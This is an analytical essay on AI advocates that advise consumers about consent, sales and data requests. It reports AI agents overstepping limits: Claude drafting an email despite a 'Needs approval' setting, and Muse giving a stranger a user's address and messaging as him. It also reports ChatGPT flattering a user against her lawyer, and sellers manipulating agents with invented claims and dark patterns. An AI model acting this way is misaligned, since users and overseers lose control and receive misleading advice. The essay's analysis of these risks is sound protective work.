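The advocate will also read material that the seller wrote, which can influence an AI system through ordinary marketing as well as hidden instructions. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that AI recommendations favour well-known brands, and that a rival can overcome this by adding authoritative claims to its product description. The claims worked even when the clinical evidence behind them was invented. They had about the same effect as a product rating 0.17 points higher, and they cost nothing to write. A filter for hidden instructions would not catch them, because they look like normal advertising.

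Web pages also contain "dark patterns", designs that push visitors towards choices they would not otherwise make. Common examples are a pre-ticked box and a hard-to-find cancel button. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested agents that browse the web on a person's behalf. On versions of the tasks without manipulation, the leading agents succeeded more than 99% of the time and never ended up with the outcome the dark pattern was meant to produce, so the manipulation was responsible for their failures on the other versions. Obstruction, which makes the user's preferred choice harder to carry out, worked best. It succeeded in 97% of cases on average against one type of agent and 89% against another.

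*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) points out that people often give up when a website becomes frustrating. This can protect them, since a shopper who abandons an annoying checkout keeps her money. An agent that keeps trying until it finds a way to finish may buy the wrong product. *DECEPTICON* traces the weakness mainly to the underlying models and suggests that better instructions may not fix it.

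These agents had to click through pages, but an advocate doesn't need to. It can read the fund's terms as plain text and report to Maria without filling in any form, so a hard-to-find cancel button cannot trap it. It would still read any false or selective claims in the text. Its maker could have it check important claims against a regulator's register or another source the seller does not control.

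The seller can also learn about the user from her advocate. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for a consumer described to it in words. A seller could infer from the conversation alone how much the buyer was willing to pay, and its estimate rose by nearly a dollar for each extra dollar the buyer would have paid. Alavi and Nozari conclude that instructions to the agent cannot prevent this, because the agent has to describe what its user wants to shop for her. An advocate for Maria would do better to collect the seller's documents without discussing her needs.

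### Whether Maria can speak in confidence

A client can usually tell her lawyer things she would hide from everyone else, because attorney-client privilege keeps those conversations from the other side in a lawsuit. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), a New York judge ruled that a defendant's conversations with an AI system had no such protection.

Heppner was an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned he was the target of an investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not asked him to, though he later shared the results with them. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

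Judge Rakoff gave three reasons for letting the prosecutors read Heppner's conversations with Claude. First, Claude is not a lawyer, and privilege depends on a trusting relationship with a licensed professional who owes duties and can face discipline. Second, the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy said it could collect them, use them for training and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Third, Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving it. Rakoff thought the third point was closer than the others. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, and the conversations might have been privileged. By typing in what his lawyers had told him, Heppner also gave up any protection for that information.

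Heppner also lost under the work-product doctrine, a separate rule that protects material prepared for a lawsuit, because his lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them. Other courts have applied that rule more generously. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided in Michigan the same month, a woman representing herself kept protection for work she had done with AI. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, the judge called AI platforms "tools, not persons", so using one did not count as showing the work to an opponent. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that the judge did not decide whether attorney-client privilege applied. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado court ruled the same way on work product at the end of March, though Greenwood notes the court set conditions for handling protected material. Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus*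 (2026) concludes that the three decisions leave the law uncertain.

Even if British courts followed the generous rulings, Maria would probably not benefit, because the work-product rule covers preparation for a lawsuit and she is deciding whether to invest. If she later sued the operator for undue influence, its lawyers could ask for everything she had told the advocate. A remark such as "I know it's risky, but I fancy a gamble" would help them argue that she had decided freely.

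Conversations with an AI adviser may not stay private even if its operator wants them to. Owen (2026) reports in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI lost a fight in December to keep a user's chat logs secret in lawsuits brought by victims, their families and the government of British Columbia. That dispute was about public access, not privilege.

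A law firm could supply the advocate and direct its work, which would fit the possibility that Judge Rakoff left open. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for businesses, and warns that the ruling's reasoning also applies to some paid business services. But involving a lawyer would raise the price, and much of what Maria needs is financial advice, which privilege may not cover. A legislature could instead protect conversations with certified advocates, letting a regulator inspect transcripts but barring the operator from using what Maria had said.

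### Whether it may give legal advice at all

An advocate that explains a contract to Maria may be doing work that the law reserves for lawyers. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life accused OpenAI of practising law without a licence in Illinois. *Emerging Perils Of Ai Providing Legal Advice* (Ware, 2026) describes the complaint, which no court had yet ruled on.

Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim for disability benefits with Nippon in 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen the claim, but her lawyer told her she could not. According to Nippon, she showed the lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her, and ChatGPT agreed that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft 21 motions and several other filings. The court refused to reopen the case. Nippon alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged, and that ChatGPT encouraged her to break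 the settlement.

If the account is accurate, Dela Torre's human adviser told her something unwelcome, and her AI adviser talked her out of believing him. No seller had paid for the AI's advice. An adviser can fail its user just by agreeing with her, so an audit should include cases where the user wants to hear the wrong answer. In Maria's case, the auditor could have her tell the advocate that she has already decided to buy the fund, then check whether it still mentions the charges.

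The party that sued was also the user's opponent. A fund company that lost a sale might sue the maker of an advocate, and fear of being sued could push makers towards bland advice, much as it did the Australian solicitors. A licence for AI advocates could set minimum standards and give some protection to makers that meet them. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission had already acted against DoNotPay, which Genasci Smith and colleagues say had exaggerated the abilities of its "AI lawyer".

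### Whether it still beats a hurried human

None of these tests measures whether human advisers would pass. In the studies of guarantors, solicitors often had no information about the borrower's finances and sometimes felt obliged to the people who referred clients to them. An AI advocate with several of the weaknesses above might still do better than a solicitor who spends fifteen minutes reading out a form.

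AI agents do seem to be more thorough than people. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five AI models with records of human shoppers, and the AI agents examined more of the options. The agents were least likely to look at listings in the middle of the page, but more reasoning reduced this bias when they made their final choice. A wide search is much of what Maria needs, because the assistant may have left out the cheaper funds.

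An AI adviser's low cost strengthens the argument further. With the invented numbers in the earlier cost-benefit rule, a human adviser who charges £300 has to stop about 62% of bad deals to be worth requiring, while an AI adviser that costs £2 has to stop only 2.2%. The AI adviser could share most of the assistant's mistakes, be misled by some of the seller's claims and still stop enough bad deals to be worth requiring.

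But the calculation assumes that a poor advocate does no harm beyond stopping some good deals. If Maria is hesitating and the advocate wrongly approves the fund, she may invest because of the approval. If x is the share of all bad deals that go ahead only because the advocate approved them, the benefit is p·(q − x)·L. An advocate that stops 5% of bad deals and causes another 5% to go ahead has no benefit, even if it is free. A seller that misleads the advocate raises x, so the tests for payment and manipulation matter even when the fee is trivial.

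A flaw in an AI advocate can also harm more people than a careless solicitor, who harms his own clients. If a fund company finds a sentence that makes a popular AI advocate approve its fund, it can use that sentence on every user of that advocate the same day. An auditor would have to keep testing advocates against sellers' latest pages, and somebody would need the authority to suspend an advocate as soon as it failed.

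## How people answer consent requests from AI agents in use

An advocate can help a user answer a consent request only if the user receives one. Many agents act on permission the user gave earlier, or let a second AI model approve the action, so the user may not see a prompt. When a prompt does appear, the limited evidence suggests that people usually approve it.

### How agents get permission

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They gave most of the agents access to a test Gmail account or a folder of files, tried each setting, and noted what the agents did without asking.

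In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, the user had to approve every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve in advance. OpenAI treats payments by its Dots agents similarly. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that lets agents pay without access to the card details and requires a security check for every purchase. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and confirms with something like a fingerprint or Face ID. A fingerprint is good evidence of who approved a purchase, but it doesn't show whether she thought about it. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

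Standing permissions cover many actions at once. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they choose what a dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that permissions for Meta's agent Muse can cover a single transaction, a task, a whole service or a period of time, and can separate read access from write access.

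These permissions may be easier to give than to withdraw. Once Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had permission to delete files in a folder, it kept that permission for the whole session, even if the user reopened the session later. New sessions started without it. Michael and Roesner could revoke the permission only through the operating system or by uninstalling the app. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission.

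With automatic approval, another AI model reviews the action in the user's place. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a setting for this that is off by default. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot could skip the user's approval without disclosing it. They set it to "Needs approval" and asked for an email, and Claude created the draft without asking them first. A browser log showed that Claude had marked the action as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

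The inference was reasonable, and an unsent draft does little harm. But a user who chose that setting would expect to see every request, and so would an advocate who relied on those prompts to know when to step in. ChatGPT's agent mode gave the user even less control, because it worked in a remote browser with no permissions to set and could open Gmail without asking.

Muse combines all three methods. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes Sentinel, a checkpoint between the agent and the outside world that the agent cannot override. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel looks for a permission that already covers the action and asks the user if it finds none. Sentinel can also block the action.

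| How the agent gets permission | Example | When an advocate could advise |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt before each action | A purchase with ChatGPT Wallet | Before the user approves |
| Standing permission | Muse's access to a service for a set period | When the user grants or renews it |
| Approval by a second model | Codex's automatic review | When the user turns it on |

Sentinel is separate from the agent, as an advocate would be, but Meta runs both. Meta's AI chief told Axios that Muse carried no advertising, but the company was exploring ways to make money from commerce. Sentinel checks whether the user has authorised an action, not whether the action is good for her. If Maria's assistant worked this way and she had once let it invest for her, it might move the £20,000 without asking her.

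Researchers have mostly designed permission systems to stop hackers and honest mistakes. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, all but one were built on the assumption that the company providing the agent was benign. The exception was designed to keep the user's private data from reaching the company's servers, not to catch a recommendation that a seller had paid for.

### What a 93% approval rate can show

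Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of its permission prompts, according to Techlicious. Anthropic says this rate leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Meta executives told Axios they had the same worry about Muse, and designed it to ask only about more sensitive actions.

Approval fatigue is plausible, but the 93% doesn't prove it. Careful users would also approve most prompts if most of the requests were sensible. Let b be the share of requests that a careful user would refuse, and t the share that users actually examine. Suppose they refuse every bad request they examine and approve everything else. Then

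approval rate = 1 − t × b

An approval rate of 93% means that t × b is 0.07, and very different situations produce that number.

| Bad requests (b) | Requests examined (t) | Bad requests approved per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 70% | 30 |
| 20% | 35% | 130 |
| 35% | 20% | 280 |

Users catch every bad request in the top row, where an advocate would add only delay, but they miss four in five in the bottom row. The top rows seem more likely for Claude Code, because a programmer has usually just asked for the job that the command is meant to do. That is a guess about coding, and it is little evidence about an assistant whose operator earns money when the user says yes.

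The settings also affect which prompts are counted. Users who permanently allow routine commands are no longer asked about them, so their remaining prompts are the more doubtful ones, and approving 93% of those would be more worrying. But Claude Code has a mode that skips permission checks, so some of the least careful users may not be counted at all. The figure is a share of prompts, not people, so a small number of heavy users could account for much of it.

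An operator could measure attention directly by planting requests that nobody should approve, such as one to send a private file to an unrelated address, and cancelling the action if the user approved. If users refused 20 of 100 planted requests, t would be about 20%. With a 93% approval rate, b would then be 35%, the bottom row of the table. The estimate would be too optimistic if real bad requests were harder to spot than planted ones, as one involving a plausible fund with high charges probably would be. Users would also have to agree to the testing beforehand.

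The time people take to answer is another clue to whether they understood the request. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, recalls building a system at a consumer technology company that showed users new terms of service and recorded which version each person accepted. Half of them spent less than four seconds on the screen. Nobody can read terms of service that quickly, so these users' records proved only that they had accepted the terms, not that they had understood them. A quick answer is weaker evidence of poor understanding when the request is familiar. A user who renews the same £5 subscription every month may need only two seconds to decide well.

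### Getting used to prompts

The best evidence that people stop noticing warnings predates AI agents. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt of 25.4 million warnings, in which Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of the warnings about a website's security certificate. This figure has the same weakness as Anthropic's, because users may have been right to ignore the warnings, which often appear on harmless sites whose owners have made a mistake. The article also cites a 2020 review that is more direct evidence, because it found that attention fades after only two or three exposures.

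If attention fades that quickly, an assistant's small requests affect how the user answers its large ones. By the time Maria sees the prompt about the fund, she may have approved hundreds of similar-looking prompts that turned out well. This can happen without the operator planning it. Asking permission for everything may leave her less careful about the one request that matters, even though it looks cautious.

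The recent experiments covered earlier do not test this directly. In the *AI Watchdog* study, a barking dog made people go along with fewer manipulative suggestions, but the dog was new to them and they did not live with it for months. Michael and Roesner tested the agents, not the people who use them. A useful study would follow ordinary users from their first week with an agent and check whether they refuse fewer planted requests over the following months.

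Designers can reduce the number of prompts. Digital Applied recommends that an agent decide whether to ask based on whether the action can be undone. An agent could save a draft email without asking, because the user can delete it, but would have to ask before sending it. The same test could help decide when someone needs an advocate. Maria has less need of one for a fund she can leave within two weeks at no cost than for one that locks up her savings for five years, even if the sum is the same. Operators could also make more actions reversible, for example by holding a large transfer for a day before it goes through.

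### A stranger outside the house

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let the AI agent Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*). Within a day, Muse agreed to a sale, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb didn't know about the visit.

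Robb and the buyer later made peace, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. Meta was still investigating when Sood (2026) described the case in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*. Headlines blamed the agent, though it was still unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on one that Robb had already given.

If Muse exceeded its permissions, an advocate's advice at the moment of consent could not have helped, because Muse never asked Robb about the address. The remedy would be a better checkpoint. Sheasha wrote on the day Muse launched that it "can and will still make mistakes", though Meta expected its safety systems to make them rarer and less damaging.

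If Robb had given Muse broad permission to deal with buyers, an advocate might have helped when he set it up. A good one would have asked whether Muse could reveal where he lived or arrange a visit without telling him. Robb would probably have said no to both. Without those limits, a checkpoint might not distinguish a message containing an address from any other reply to a buyer.

But none of the triggers considered so far would have given him an advocate. A used keyboard costs far less than £5,000, and nobody had paid Meta for his agreement. The sale was risky because of the information exchanged. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that there is "no taking back" data that an agent has already seen, and the same is true of an address in a stranger's phone.

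A fixed rule would have protected Robb more simply than an adviser. Muse could require the user's approval for each message that gives a home address or confirms that somebody is at home. These prompts would be rare enough for people to notice, and few people would want them removed. An advocate is more useful when the right answer depends on the person, as it does with Maria's savings.

### Services that already answer for users

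Some people already use tools to help with requests for their data, though these are much simpler than Freiberger's proposed guardian agent, which would read each site's policy. Global Privacy Control, for example, is a browser setting that sends every website the user visits a signal not to sell or share her data. It replaced Do Not Track, which websites could ignore. California law requires businesses to treat the newer signal as a valid refusal, and several other states, including Colorado and Connecticut, have similar rules. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle accusations by California's attorney general that it had, among other things, ignored the signal. From January 2027, California will require browser makers to offer such a setting.

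The number of people who have chosen the signal is hard to measure because Brave and DuckDuckGo send it by default, so a count of browsers that send it would include users who have never heard of it. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company complies, because it can receive the signal and sell the data anyway.

Legal force probably matters a lot here. Websites have their own voluntary signal, a file called robots.txt that lists what automated visitors should leave alone. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Kadaboina cites, covers 30 agents. Only six have an explicit statement that their bots respect the file, and 16 have no clear statement about such exclusions. An agent without a clear statement may still respect the file, but a website owner cannot count on it.

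California law lets people use an authorised agent, which is a person or organisation that makes privacy requests for them. Consumer Reports runs one called Permission Slip, an app that asks companies to stop selling a user's data or to delete it. Companies have sometimes made such agents inconvenient to use. In 2025 California's privacy regulator fined Honda $632,500 for several breaches, including requiring people to confirm directly with Honda that they had authorised an agent to opt out for them. This requirement defeats much of the purpose of using an agent, which is to have someone else deal with the company.

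AI advocates could meet the same resistance. Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, and some retailers have banned agents too. Businesses have reasons for these restrictions, such as stopping bots from booking every table. But an advocate needs to open a seller's pages to check the seller's claims, so a law that required advocates would also have to guarantee them access.

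India has gone further and put the intermediary into law. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets people use a registered "consent manager" to give, review and withdraw consent to the use of their data through one service. Under the 2025 rules, a consent manager must be an Indian company with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees. It must act in a fiduciary capacity towards the user, avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that want the user's data, and pass that data along in a form it cannot read.

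The rules delayed registration until November 2026 and most of the companies' duties until May 2027, so there is hardly any experience of how the scheme works. On paper, the scheme comes closer to an independent advocate than anything in Britain or America, because the law itself imposes the duty of loyalty. But the Act covers Maria's data, not her savings, and a consent manager carries and records her decisions without any duty to tell her that a request is a bad idea.

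Global Privacy Control and Permission Slip avoid the need for advice in another way, because they are mainly tools for saying no. A user who opts out of data sales usually loses little and can change her mind. Automatic refusal would be just as simple for investment decisions, but much less useful.

### When one agent's "yes" passes to another

Agents increasingly call other agents. Suppose a user asks her assistant to compare retirement funds. The assistant calls an analysis agent, whose terms allow it to keep her figures and charge for extra work. The assistant accepts the terms, and the analysis agent sends her figures to a third agent that predicts how long she will live. The user sees only a list of funds, not the terms or where her figures went.

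Kadaboina points out that login systems control whether one agent may use another's service, but not the conditions of use, such as whether the service may keep the user's figures or pass them on. When those conditions change, a person sees a banner with the new terms the next time she logs in. The two widely used agent protocols that Kadaboina examined had no equivalent, so an agent could go on working under new terms that neither it nor its user had looked at.

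Those terms may still bind her. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. Kadaboina reads this to mean that the user is bound by what her agent accepts, even if she doesn't know about it.

The section rules out only the argument that there is no contract because no person took part. It leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law, so a user can still rely on defences such as fraud or undue influence. It also doesn't directly cover cases where an agent ignores its user's instructions. According to Rida, an agent that exceeds its authority generally does not bind the user under European law.

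Kadaboina proposes a better way for agents to agree to a service's terms. The service would publish its terms as numbered clauses that software can read. For each clause, the agent would have to record whether it understood the clause and whether it disputed it. If it disputed a clause about keeping data, for example, the service would have to block any function governed by that clause but leave the rest available. Before each later action, the agent would record which clause applied and why the action was allowed. Any change in the terms could be traced to a particular version.

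With such records, an advocate could find the clause that let the analysis agent keep the user's figures, but the agent writes its own record. Kadaboina used formal methods to check that the protocol follows its rules, for instance that no service runs without a recorded consent. Those checks can't establish that an agent's stated reasons are true, or that it understood the clauses it recorded as understood.

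Jenkins and colleagues note that a human supervisor reviewing an agent's work afterwards may see only the final output, although the important event happened several steps earlier, in a subtask or another company's service. That company may also control the logs. More detailed logs would help establish who was responsible, but they would also create another collection of the user's private information.

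A user's limits can also get lost when one agent hands work to another. Suppose each handover preserves all of her instructions 95% of the time, and the failures are unrelated. Five handovers would then preserve them only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and an advocate who reviewed only the first agent's behaviour could miss a common kind of failure. It would be safer to give the first agent less to hand over. Before the work began, the advocate could recommend a spending cap that the bank enforces, a ban on new paid contracts, and figures rounded to the nearest thousand with no name attached. Those protections would hold even if a later agent never received the instructions.

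A chain of agents would also complicate a claim of undue influence, because the user makes no decision when two agents agree on terms by themselves. Her last decision was to authorize her assistant. A court would therefore probably look hardest at that authorization, including how broad it was, what she knew about who was paying the operator, and whether anyone independent had advised her beforehand.
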